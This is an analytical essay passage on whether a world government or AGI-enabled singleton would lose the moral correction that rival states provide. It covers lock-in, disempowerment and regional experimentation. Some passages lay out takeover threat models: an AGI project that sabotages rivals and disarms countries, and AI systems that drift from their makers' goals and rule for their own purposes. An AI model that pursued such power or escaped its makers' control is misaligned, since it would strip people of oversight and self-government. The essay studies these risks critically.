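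Caplan thought the answer depended on succession. A regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it, and they are more likely to if they never see a freer and richer country. But a regime that shuts out the world falls behind its rivals, so it has to let some future leaders learn from abroad, and what they see there demoralizes them. A regime without rivals would not face this dilemma. Caplan concluded that, in politics, "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government".

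Yakovlev, the Soviet reformer who had been ambassador to Canada, fits this account well, but North Korea does not. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, even though neighboring South Korea has become much richer, and Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland before he inherited power. An heir who expects to rule a country may see a better society abroad and still prefer his own.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention among the main reasons past governments did not last. Besides Nazi Germany, it mentions the Aztec empire, which fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century, and Japan, which had almost stopped using guns while isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Its Soviet example comes from Caplan, so it doesn't add independent support. The paper concludes that a highly unified world would remove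 this source of instability.

These examples show that outsiders destabilise governments, but destabilising a government doesn't necessarily improve it. The Spanish ended Aztec human sacrifice but forced the conquered people to work for them, and Japan's return to firearms was not a moral improvement. A singleton would lose useful outside interference, but it would also avoid the harmful kind.

### No exit, and a mistake in the arithmetic

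The legal scholar Ilya Somin opposes world government but, unlike many of its opponents, dislikes nationalism and favours open borders. In Somin (2017), *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, he objects mainly that nobody could leave. A single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study what their government does. People choosing where to live have a much stronger reason, because they get what they choose. Somin admits that a world government might open the borders between its regions, which would be a large gain for the many people whom independent states now keep out, but he doubts that it would do so.

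His greatest fear is tyranny. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and says this adds up to a 37 per cent chance over a century. He repeats the figure in a later version, the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. But 37 per cent is the chance that it stays democratic:

chance of staying democratic for 100 years = 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

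chance of dictatorship within 100 years = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The mistake makes Somin's argument look weaker than it is. Still, the result depends on the annual risk of 1 per cent, which he chose only as an illustration. At 0.1 per cent, the risk over a century would be about 10 per cent.

National democracies can fail too, so the calculation doesn't by itself show that a world government is more dangerous. The difference is how easily people can recover. Suppose a democracy has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and a dictatorship has a 4 per cent chance of becoming democratic again. In the long run the country will be a dictatorship for 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, of the time. Now suppose that without foreign pressure, refuge or example the chance of recovery falls to 0.1 per cent. The share of time under dictatorship rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent, although the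 chance of collapse is the same. Nobody knows the true rates, but other states could be very valuable even if they never prevent a collapse, as long as they shorten the dictatorships that follow.

### How AI could produce a single power

In the Cato version, Somin calls world government "highly unlikely anytime soon". He has in mind international institutions that gradually gain power. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. That route starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the mental work people do.

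Suppose one project builds AGI first and can make it follow the instructions of the project's board. The AGI then helps design better AI, which helps design still better AI, until the project has systems far more capable than any person. If this goes far enough before anyone catches up, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build its own army and disarm other countries. It could also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building similar systems. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned to create one.

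MacAskill and Hadshar say the chance that a single AI project ends up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, how little the project needs from outsiders, and who runs it. They think a private company is the least likely to end up doing so, because its own government has more force and can take the company over. A government's project would still have to deal with other countries, which could threaten war or withhold essential parts for making computer chips until the government gave them a copy of the AI.

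An alliance of governments would be harder to resist than a single government, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer powerful opponents outside. MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless prefer an alliance of democracies, because the other members could oppose any member that became authoritarian. Partners would then provide some of the correction that outsiders provide now. This would work only if each partner kept real control over the AI, since a partner that could only complain would have no more power than a weak state has today. MacAskill and Hadshar hold their recommendations weakly and describe their note as work in progress.

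### Why correction from inside could weaken too

A single world power without foreign critics could still have courts, journalists and voters, and its leaders would eventually die. Domestic institutions did much to end America's post-2001 torture programme. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how AI could weaken these internal checks and cause lock-in, a point after which some feature of society, such as its ruling values, is very unlikely to change.

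One way a dominant power could prevent correction is through enforcement. It could write a constitution, train an AGI to uphold it, and build every police and military machine to obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. If later versions drifted from their original goals as they learned, officials could reload the first version to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means.

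This method could also protect good laws. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some stability may be necessary to preserve liberal democracy or basic rights. But the method would protect its designers' mistakes equally well. The American constitution of 1787 required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. Many Northerners refused to help, but machines loyal to the constitution would have enforced the requirement.

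Rulers might also live much longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself in the 1950s and filling the leadership, the police and the army with them. Long life alone might change less. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators presumably lose power in other ways, so long life would matter most where the ruler had already made coups and revolts impossible.

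The last route is to design the next generation. After AGI, most new minds would probably be artificial, and whoever made them could choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects designed to sincerely approve of the regime. Even a free society could design successors who shared its prejudices. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones accept better ideas. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morals, in which case people could lose this source of progress without noticing.

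All this depends on controlling AI far more reliably than anyone can now. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lasting control is feasible, and they are least sure about whether AI systems would keep the goals their makers gave them. They warn that if nobody solves that problem, AI systems could end up ruling the world for purposes of their own.

### Would a single power go on improving anyway?

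Most of the world has turned against slavery and now at least claims to support democracy, but Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think much of this agreement came from pressure, and so tells us little about what people would conclude if left to themselves. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they therefore reject the optimistic argument that people may discover better values as they become wiser, and that a world government would do the same and soon not need outside correction.

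Some countries ended slavery because Britain insisted, and Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing the Second World War. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious principle until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider other explanations for the spread of liberal values. These values may have spread in a single wave that depended on luck, and that would have gone differently if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Or societies that treat people as free and equal may do better in an industrial economy, an advantage that could disappear when human labour loses its economic value. Or trade may encourage countries to conform. If any of these explanations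 is right, progress would not necessarily continue after AGI. People also tend to judge the past by the values they grew up with, so history will look like progress to them whatever values it leads to.

This is a strong reason not to rely on a single power to improve by itself. But the Mormon case is an awkward example to use in defence of a divided world, because the pressure came from a central government with authority over the Church. A singleton could put the same pressure on its regions, but nobody could put such pressure on its own central government.

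Some victims get little help whether the world has one power or several. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who suffered discrimination won many reforms by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens in factory farms cannot do. Digital minds designed never to complain could not do so either. Rival governments have no more reason to speak for these victims than they had to speak for the victims of sterilization.

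### What competition can do to everyone

Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races with extremely destructive weapons or a wasteful race to colonise space. It could also stop evolution from favouring traits that nobody would want. Several harms described earlier came from competition between independent powers. A single European government would have had no rivals to race for African territory, and Finland would not have wanted landmines again without Russia on its border.

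In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives farming as a much older example. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to take up farming, move away or die, although most people would probably not have chosen this. Assadi calls a future shaped by competition in this way an evolutionary future. For example, digital minds might compete for work until the only ones left were those that cared about nothing but work.

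He considers three conditions that could prevent it:

1. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
2. Independent states could coordinate closely enough to do the same.
3. Defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

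If competition will shape the future whenever all three are missing, the chance that they are missing sets a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who put these chances at 70, 60 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 21 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi does not recommend any particular numbers, but he argues that a person can dismiss the danger only if they are very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

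The argument supports a singleton less than it first appears to, because the second and third conditions leave states independent. Both Assadi and Somin cite the international agreement that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Military agreements are harder, since each side must be sure that the other is not cheating. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software to check that a country had dismantled its nuclear warheads. The winner hid a flaw in harmless-looking code so that the software would accept objects containing very little nuclear material.

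Caplan fears a world government more than the catastrophes it would be meant to prevent. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he warns that people could use exaggerated fears of catastrophe to justify such a government, which could then turn totalitarian.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the loss of competition itself. In his essays on "cultural drift", he argues that humanity once had many small cultures, and that war, famine and disease removed those with harmful habits. Today a few large, increasingly similar cultures change their norms quickly and rarely die out, so little remains to eliminate a bad change. He often gives falling birth rates as an example. According to Assadi, Hanson also thinks that national elites may merge into a global elite that slowly becomes a kind of world government. If so, countries could stop providing real alternatives to one another long before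 they lost their independence.

Hanson judges a culture by whether it survives and grows, but an immoral culture can do both. The slave societies of the Americas, for example, grew for centuries. His argument therefore gives good reason to fear that a uniform world would be fragile, but less reason to fear that it would be cruel.

### How likely is a single power?

Published estimates look far apart, partly because they concern different events.

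| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A singleton of any kind | Eventually | More likely than not |
| Caplan, on Econlib | A totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years or more | Starting within a thousand years | 5% |
| Somin | Global totalitarianism, if a world government already exists | A century or two | Far less than 50% |
| 80,000 Hours | Totalitarian rule that becomes permanent or nearly so | Roughly the next century | Below 1% |

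All four are guesses. The lowest comes from *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. It multiplies the chances of several steps, including a 5 per cent chance that a dictator who had the technology and tried to rule permanently would succeed. The figure is low partly because the group expects the rest of the world to resist.

*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues from the main theories of international relations that humanity will probably unite under a world system of governance if it avoids extinction. But "world system of governance" covers any set of institutions that can settle disputes and ease rivalry between great powers, so it could leave states much more independence than a singleton would.

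History offers some support to both sides. States have grown larger over time, which suggested to Bostrom that there would eventually be only one. But Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A country that starts with about 15 per cent, as the United States or China would, might reach 95 per cent after a similar leap. But several countries could make the leap at nearly the same time, for example by copying or stealing one another's AI.

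A country that produced 95 per cent of the world's output might still be unable to rule the rest of the world. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. Even a country with a huge lead in AI would first need a way to block other countries' nuclear missiles or persuade them to give the missiles up.

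## Would rivalry still favour reform if AI replaced soldiers and workers?

Several independent powers may survive the arrival of AGI, for instance because they keep their nuclear weapons. People in a cruel state would then still have foreign countries to flee to or compare with their own. But much of the pressure to treat people better has come from governments' need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and AI could remove that need even if states remained rivals.

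### Why states have needed their people

Kant argued that a ruler who held his subjects back would lose trade and power to rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a modern version of this argument, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictatorship relies on police officers who can refuse to shoot.

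*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), starts from the same dependence. One of its examples, taken from research by MacInnes and others, is the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron could arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and *The Intelligence Curse* reports that power then became less centralised and economic inequality fell. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a similar change when gunpowder ended the advantage of armoured horsemen. It also mentions other explanations for the success of democracies, such as people's willingness to pay higher taxes to a government they see as their own.

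A state that needs people doesn't always treat them well. The sugar colonies needed workers and enslaved them. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) found that after 1945, among states with strong allies, democracies responded to military pressure by moving spending towards social programmes, while autocracies took as much wealth from their people as they could. Rivalry therefore favoured reform mainly where the state needed people's willing effort, or where people could already make demands.

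### What changes when machines do the work

Suppose a reform gives people more freedom and better schools, which raises what they produce by 20 per cent but costs the state 5 per cent of national output. If people produce a share s of that output, then:

change in national output = 0.20 × s − 0.05

| Share of output that people produce | Effect of the reform on national output |
|---|---|
| 60% | +7% |
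| 25% | 0 |
| 5% | −4% |

Labour has received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. When people produce that much, a state that refuses the reform falls behind its rivals. If they produced only 5 per cent, a state that adopted it would fall behind instead, and rivalry would work against reform.

The numbers are invented, and the cost might not stay at 5 per cent of output. If AI made the economy ten times as large and the schools still cost the same, they would take only 0.5 per cent, which a rich state could easily afford. Drago and Laine doubt that wealth would solve the problem. In *The Intelligence Curse* they argue that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that international tension has risen even though the world has never been richer.

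Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which a state could stop depending on its people:

- It could live on taxes from AI companies, and so lose a reason to develop its citizens' skills.
- It could use machines as police and soldiers. Machines would not refuse orders out of sympathy, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it began.
- It could let AI draft and interpret its laws, which might become too complicated for citizens to challenge.

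People might still vote but have little influence on what the government did. The state could pay everyone an income from AI profits, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. A government with a robot army would still need the firms that built the robots, and Palladium's *War by Other Means* argues that political power has already begun to move from the people to those firms. It adds that humans still predominate on the battlefield.

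The effect on reform would vary between the channels:

| Channel | How it has favoured reform | If AI replaced soldiers and workers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Free and educated people made a state stronger | Weakens most, and could reverse |
| Migration | A harsh state lost workers to its rivals | Losing people costs a state little, and rivals have less reason to admit them |
| Coercion | Governments needed foreign trade, loans and aid | Weakens against states with their own AI, but may grow stronger against the rest |
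| Learning | Governments could see freer states doing well | Continues, but freer states may no longer do better |
| Emulation | Governments wanted the respect of leading states | Continues, but depends on which states lead |

Emulation could work against reform if the wrong states lead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least power. Gunitsky found that governments copied rising powers in the twentieth century, and other governments would have reason to copy these countries too.

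Automation would also remove the motive for some old wrongs. Cuban planters bought slaves because they needed labour, and King Leopold's agents took hostages to make people collect rubber. A state with cheap robots would have no economic reason for slavery, forced labour or conscription. Its people would be less likely to be exploited but more likely to be neglected, and they would have fewer ways to resist repression.

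### What oil states suggest

The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine argue that such states tend to neglect their people because educating them brings the government no extra revenue. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and still needs people to manage it.

The record of oil states is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor dictatorships in the 1970s, and both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share the money when they face a credible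 threat of revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* responds that a government with advanced AI could detect nearly every such threat.

Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, and it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. So voters who control a government before the money arrives may be able to keep control of it. Similarly, *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to care for citizens.

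The comparison is imperfect because Norway's government still needed Norwegian soldiers, officials and teachers. If a future government tried to ignore an election, its machines might carry out its orders. Voters' control would be more secure if the law and the design of the machines prevented any one leader from commanding them all.

### Would reputation be enough?

Several reforms, such as votes for women in Turkey and the end of the death penalty in Europe, had little to do with a need for workers. Governments would presumably still care about their reputation after AGI, if only because their leaders want respect. Forethought's essay on moral convergence notes that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago.

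But governments can easily pretend to reform, and foreign example has changed laws more reliably than practice. When governments carried out what they had promised, they often did so because people at home could force them to. Black Southerners could defend the American civil rights laws with their votes, and Norwegian workers could strike. If AI weakened that power, emulation might still spread good laws, but fewer governments would obey them.

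### How several powers could freeze in place

Even in a world of several powers, a strong defensive advantage could stop outsiders from bringing change. In the past such advantages were temporary, because new weapons overcame castles and trenches. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that an advantage could last indefinitely if it still held after people had invented every possible weapon. The distances between star systems might also protect whoever settled them first.

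Safety from attack would remove the fear behind such wrongs as the scramble for Africa. But if Germany had been safe from attack, nobody could have ended its sterilization programme by defeating it. Caplan thought isolation would leave a totalitarian government weaker than its rivals, but a regime with its own AI and an impregnable defence could close its borders and remain safe. It could then lock in its values at home without ruling anyone else.

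AI could also enforce treaties between countries, much as it could enforce a single power's constitution. Each government would have to verify that the other's police and military machines had the goal of upholding the treaty, so both governments would need a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. MacAskill thinks that this is possible in principle and that both sides might want such a treaty to avoid war. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying agreements, though its concern is the risks of rapid AI progress, not permanent treaties.

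The effect of such a treaty on reform would depend on its terms. It could ban slavery permanently or oblige each government to return the other's fugitives. If the five slaveholding powers of 1742 had been able to guarantee one another's colonies this way, later governments that turned against slavery might have found their own forces defending it. A treaty that expired after twenty years could prevent a war with much less risk of preserving an unjust practice.

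### How several powers could become one

The balance might not last, because one country could outgrow the others without attacking them. The researcher Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, if two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so growth might keep speeding up. Most economists don't expect AGI to raise growth that much. If it did, Davidson's simplest model gives each country's output after t years as:

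Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output, and k sets how strongly output increases the growth rate. If k is 0.001 and a leader starts with 60 units of output while the rest of the world has 40, the leader at first grows by 6 per cent a year and the rest of the world by 4 per cent.

| Year | Leader | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
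| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula soon gives infinite output, so real growth would have to slow before then. It also assumes that the leader starts with more than half of the world's output. Otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but Davidson calculates that a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take its share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

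Davidson's main doubt about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that other countries can copy what the leader discovers. American AI would be most useful with factories and workers that are mostly abroad, so American companies would compete to sell it there, and the new robots might come from Germany. To stop this, a government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human employees would be left to leak them.

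Davidson thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Anthropic, an American AI company that would benefit because it competes with Chinese companies, has called for tighter controls on Chinese access to computing power so that democracies can lock in their lead. Such a bloc might begin with better norms than its rivals, but if it succeeded, it would have no equally powerful rival to correct it. If the controls went beyond chips to trade, study and travel, they would also cut the ties through which, on Levitsky and Way's evidence, democracy spread in the 1990s.

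A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, others could later match its technology and still be far behind.

### Who has AI power in late 2026

AI power is already concentrated in two countries, with the United States well ahead of China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. It forecasts that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the American chip designer. The American lead in model quality is smaller. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*,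 published in November 2026, puts it at six to nine months, and Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) reports that Chinese labs have been catching up by using their computing power more efficiently.

The United States, the current leader, also depends on others. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in computing clusters fragile, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition limit building at home while China and the Gulf states invest. This evidence makes two main AI powers look more likely than many. States would then have far fewer examples to emulate than in the Europe Gibbon described.

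### Does the history of competition carry over?

Defenders of a divided world often argue that competition between scientists, companies and countries has served humanity better than central coordination. MacAskill largely agrees about the past but doubts that we can infer much from it about a world with AGI. He adds that today's divided world may not be so good if we count its treatment of animals and the risk of human extinction.

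In his view, liberal democracies did well partly because they were good at science and economic growth, an advantage that will disappear once every society has advanced technology. Liberal institutions also helped people with different values avoid damaging conflict, but future minds could be designed to agree, and he suspects that societies could keep the peace without democracy. He says he is torn but still starts with a strong preference for decentralised power.

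His point about growth is more convincing, because it follows from the same loss of dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe. His point about conflict is only a suspicion. Both concern how competition rewards free societies. Even without those rewards, people in a harsh state could still see that others lived better under a different government, as East Germans could, but they would have less power to make their own government change.

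## Can a single world order keep different societies and experiments alive?

A single world power could let different societies live in different ways. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might maintain an "internal ecology of different societies" to make up for the lack of outsiders. He compared such a singleton to a liberal democratic state, where people pursue their own aims under one set of laws. If the ruler were a superintelligent machine, it might do little more than keep the peace, and its subjects might hardly notice it.

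The regions of a single world order could replace independent states as a source of moral correction only if they tried different practices without copying one another too soon. People elsewhere would need to see the results, including what happened to anyone a practice hurt. People in a region with cruel practices would need to be able to leave. The regions would also need enough power to refuse the central government, or they could correct one another but not their common ruler. Countries that let their regions set different policies offer some evidence on whether these conditions can be met.

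### Copying too soon

Suppose 25 regions must each choose between boot camps and probation for young offenders, and that probation works better. Each region runs a small trial, which has a 70 per cent chance of giving the right answer. The regions then decide one after another. Each sees what earlier regions chose but not their trial results, and follows its own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced.

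The first region adopts boot camps because its trial happens to favour them. The second region gets the same misleading result and does the same. The third region's trial favours probation, but the first two regions chose boot camps, so it reasonably puts the chance that boot camps are better at 70 per cent and adopts them too. Every later region reasons the same way, so all 25 adopt boot camps, even if the other 23 trials all favour probation.

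The first two regions will both be wrong 9 per cent of the time and both right 49 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the third region starts afresh. Therefore:

chance of settling on the worse policy = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16 per cent

If all 25 regions had compared their trials before choosing and then followed the majority, the chance would have been about 2 per cent. Economists call this form of herd behaviour an information cascade. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that groups in laboratory experiments largely behave as the theory predicts. Some participants trust their own evidence over the crowd's, which helps those who decide after them.

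Publishing the trial results would prevent this mistake, but sharing results can cause a different one. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both researchers get mildly discouraging results. After all four share their results, even the most optimistic puts the chance at 46 per cent, so nobody tries the treatment again. If she had known only her own result, she would have put the chance at 56 per cent and run another trial, which might have exposed the error.

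In Zollman's computer simulations, small groups whose members each saw only two neighbours' results found the truth more often, but more slowly, than groups whose members saw everyone's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage was limited to difficult problems, with few researchers, little data in each round and options that were almost equally good. Zollman had set the two options' success rates at 50 and 50.1 per cent. When the difference was larger, sharing fewer results mostly just slowed learning.

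A world order would therefore need some regions to keep trying the unpopular option, but it would not need to keep regions ignorant of one another. It might also let them work alone for a while before comparing results. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups did best when members saw each other's solutions only every third round. If a practice is harmful, though, the delay means that people in some regions have to live with it for longer.

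### Why regions might not run useful experiments

A region may prefer to let its neighbour take the risk of trying a new policy. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts that can each pay to try a policy, and can then either keep their own policy or copy the other's. Suppose a trial costs 0.3 and has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a successful policy is worth 1 to each district that adopts it. A district on its own would run the trial, because the expected benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost.

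If its neighbour is already trying much the same policy, the district gains from running its own trial only if that trial succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 25 per cent, so the expected gain is 0.25, which is less than the cost of 0.3, and the district waits and copies. If the two acted together, the second trial would be worth paying for, because both would benefit from its success and their combined expected gain would be 0.5.

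A district can discourage its neighbour from waiting for its results by trying a policy that suits the neighbour badly. Suppose the districts' ideal policies are 0.4 apart on some scale, such as how far a health system relies on private insurers, and a district's loss from a policy is the square of the policy's distance from the district's ideal. The districts would do best together by trying policies 0.2 apart, because each could then easily use the other's success. In the model, they instead try policies 0.5 apart. Regions left alone may therefore run too few experiments, and those they run may be too different to teach their neighbours much.

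Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that later picks one policy and imposes it on everyone. Districts compete to have their policy chosen, which can make them experiment more and try policies that others could accept. Callander's example, in Andrews (2015), is Massachusetts's health reform under Governor Mitt Romney, which became a model for President Obama's national law.

This arrangement would not suit a singleton that wanted to keep its regions different, because it encourages better experiments through the prospect of a single policy for all regions afterwards. If both experiments succeed, the central government in the model chooses the policy closest to what the typical voter wants. A region that had stopped mistreating an unpopular minority could easily have its reform overturned.

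### China's policy experiments

China has run the largest set of regional trials in recent history. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. Typically, a ministry tried a policy in a few places, sometimes added more, and then decided whether to extend it nationwide. About 54 per cent of the experiments became national policy.

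The country's planning commission says that test sites should be representative, but in about 81 per cent of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to political incentives. Local officials who hoped for promotion were keener to take part, and patronage influenced which places ministers chose.

The officials also worked to make their trials succeed. Local governments spent almost 5 per cent more than usual on the policy area during a trial, but not when the policy later went national. The central government did not fully allow for this when it judged the results. If a test site happened to receive extra money from land sales during a trial, the policy was more likely to become national, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Places that resembled the test sites benefited most from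 the policies that went national.

Moral experiments could suffer from the same bias, probably more severely. An official whose career depends on the central government has little reason to report that its favourite policy hurts people. During the Cold War, by contrast, Soviet propagandists were eager to tell the world about American segregation.

A central government can also lose interest in experiments. In China, the number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced more than 115,000 policies and found that local officials had played a large part in creating and spreading them. Since 2013, the system has rewarded officials for strictly enforcing central policies rather than inventing their own. Luo and colleagues estimate that the economic costs of this change have far outweighed its benefits.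 China's experience shows that local experiments can depend on the central government's willingness to reward them. Most of the evidence is about economic policy in a one-party state, though, so it doesn't show that a democratic world government would also stop rewarding them.

### Whom American states copy

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described American states as laboratories that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied how 602 state policies spread from the 1950s to 2020. Until about 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states had adopted it. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party as that state have already adopted the policy.

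One example is Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. When it began in 1966, a state's voting record made no difference to how soon the state joined. But when the federal government later offered to pay nearly all the cost of extending Medicaid to more adults, Republican states were much slower to accept than Democratic states, although a larger share of their people would have benefited.

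DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the policies worked, and they present their results as descriptive rather than causal. Still, if governments learn only from their own party, they will miss much of what they could learn from the other party's experiments. A world with a hundred regions but two worldwide parties might have little more variety than one with two regions.

### Local freedom can protect cruelty

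The independence that lets a region experiment also lets it mistreat people. After 1877, when federal troops stopped protecting elected governments in the South, white politicians gradually took the vote away from most black Southerners and passed segregation laws. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching, but Southern senators blocked it, arguing that it would violate states' rights.

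About six million black Southerners moved to the North and West between 1910 and 1970. Their freedom to leave was valuable, but freeing those who stayed took a mass movement and a federal government willing to overrule the states. In Mississippi, the share of black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent within roughly two years of the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

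But central power has also been used against the victims. In 1850 Congress strengthened the law that required people who had escaped slavery to be returned, even from states that had abolished it. Wisconsin's highest court declared the law unconstitutional in 1854, and the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1859. Many fugitives went on to Canada, where American law could not reach them, but in a singleton there would be no other country to escape to.

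The campaign against Mormon polygamy shows how ending one practice can also destroy something valuable. Congress banned polygamy in the territories in 1862, and courts later sent more than a thousand men to prison. In 1887 Congress dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and allowed the government to seize much of its property. The Church gave up new plural marriages three years later.

The same law took the vote away from women in Utah, who had gained it in 1870, half a century before most American women. Some opponents of polygamy had hoped in vain that Mormon women would use their votes against it. In acting against a practice that many Americans thought degrading to women, Congress also ended one of the earliest experiments in women's suffrage. Utah's women regained the vote only when the territory became a state in 1896.

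A world government would face the same choice on a larger scale. If it couldn't intervene, it would leave victims to their local rulers, and if it could, it would act on its own view of what is cruel, with no foreign state to show that it was mistaken. It could reduce this danger by enforcing only a short list of protections, such as bans on killing and slavery and a right to leave, but the list would cover only the wrongs that the people who wrote it recognised.

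### The right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick relied heavily on this right in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He proposed a "framework for utopia" in which people could freely found, join and leave communities of any kind. A community could be as strict as its members liked, but could not force its way of life on others. A central authority would settle disputes, stop communities from attacking one another and protect the right to leave. Cruel communities would then lose members without the authority having to judge their customs.

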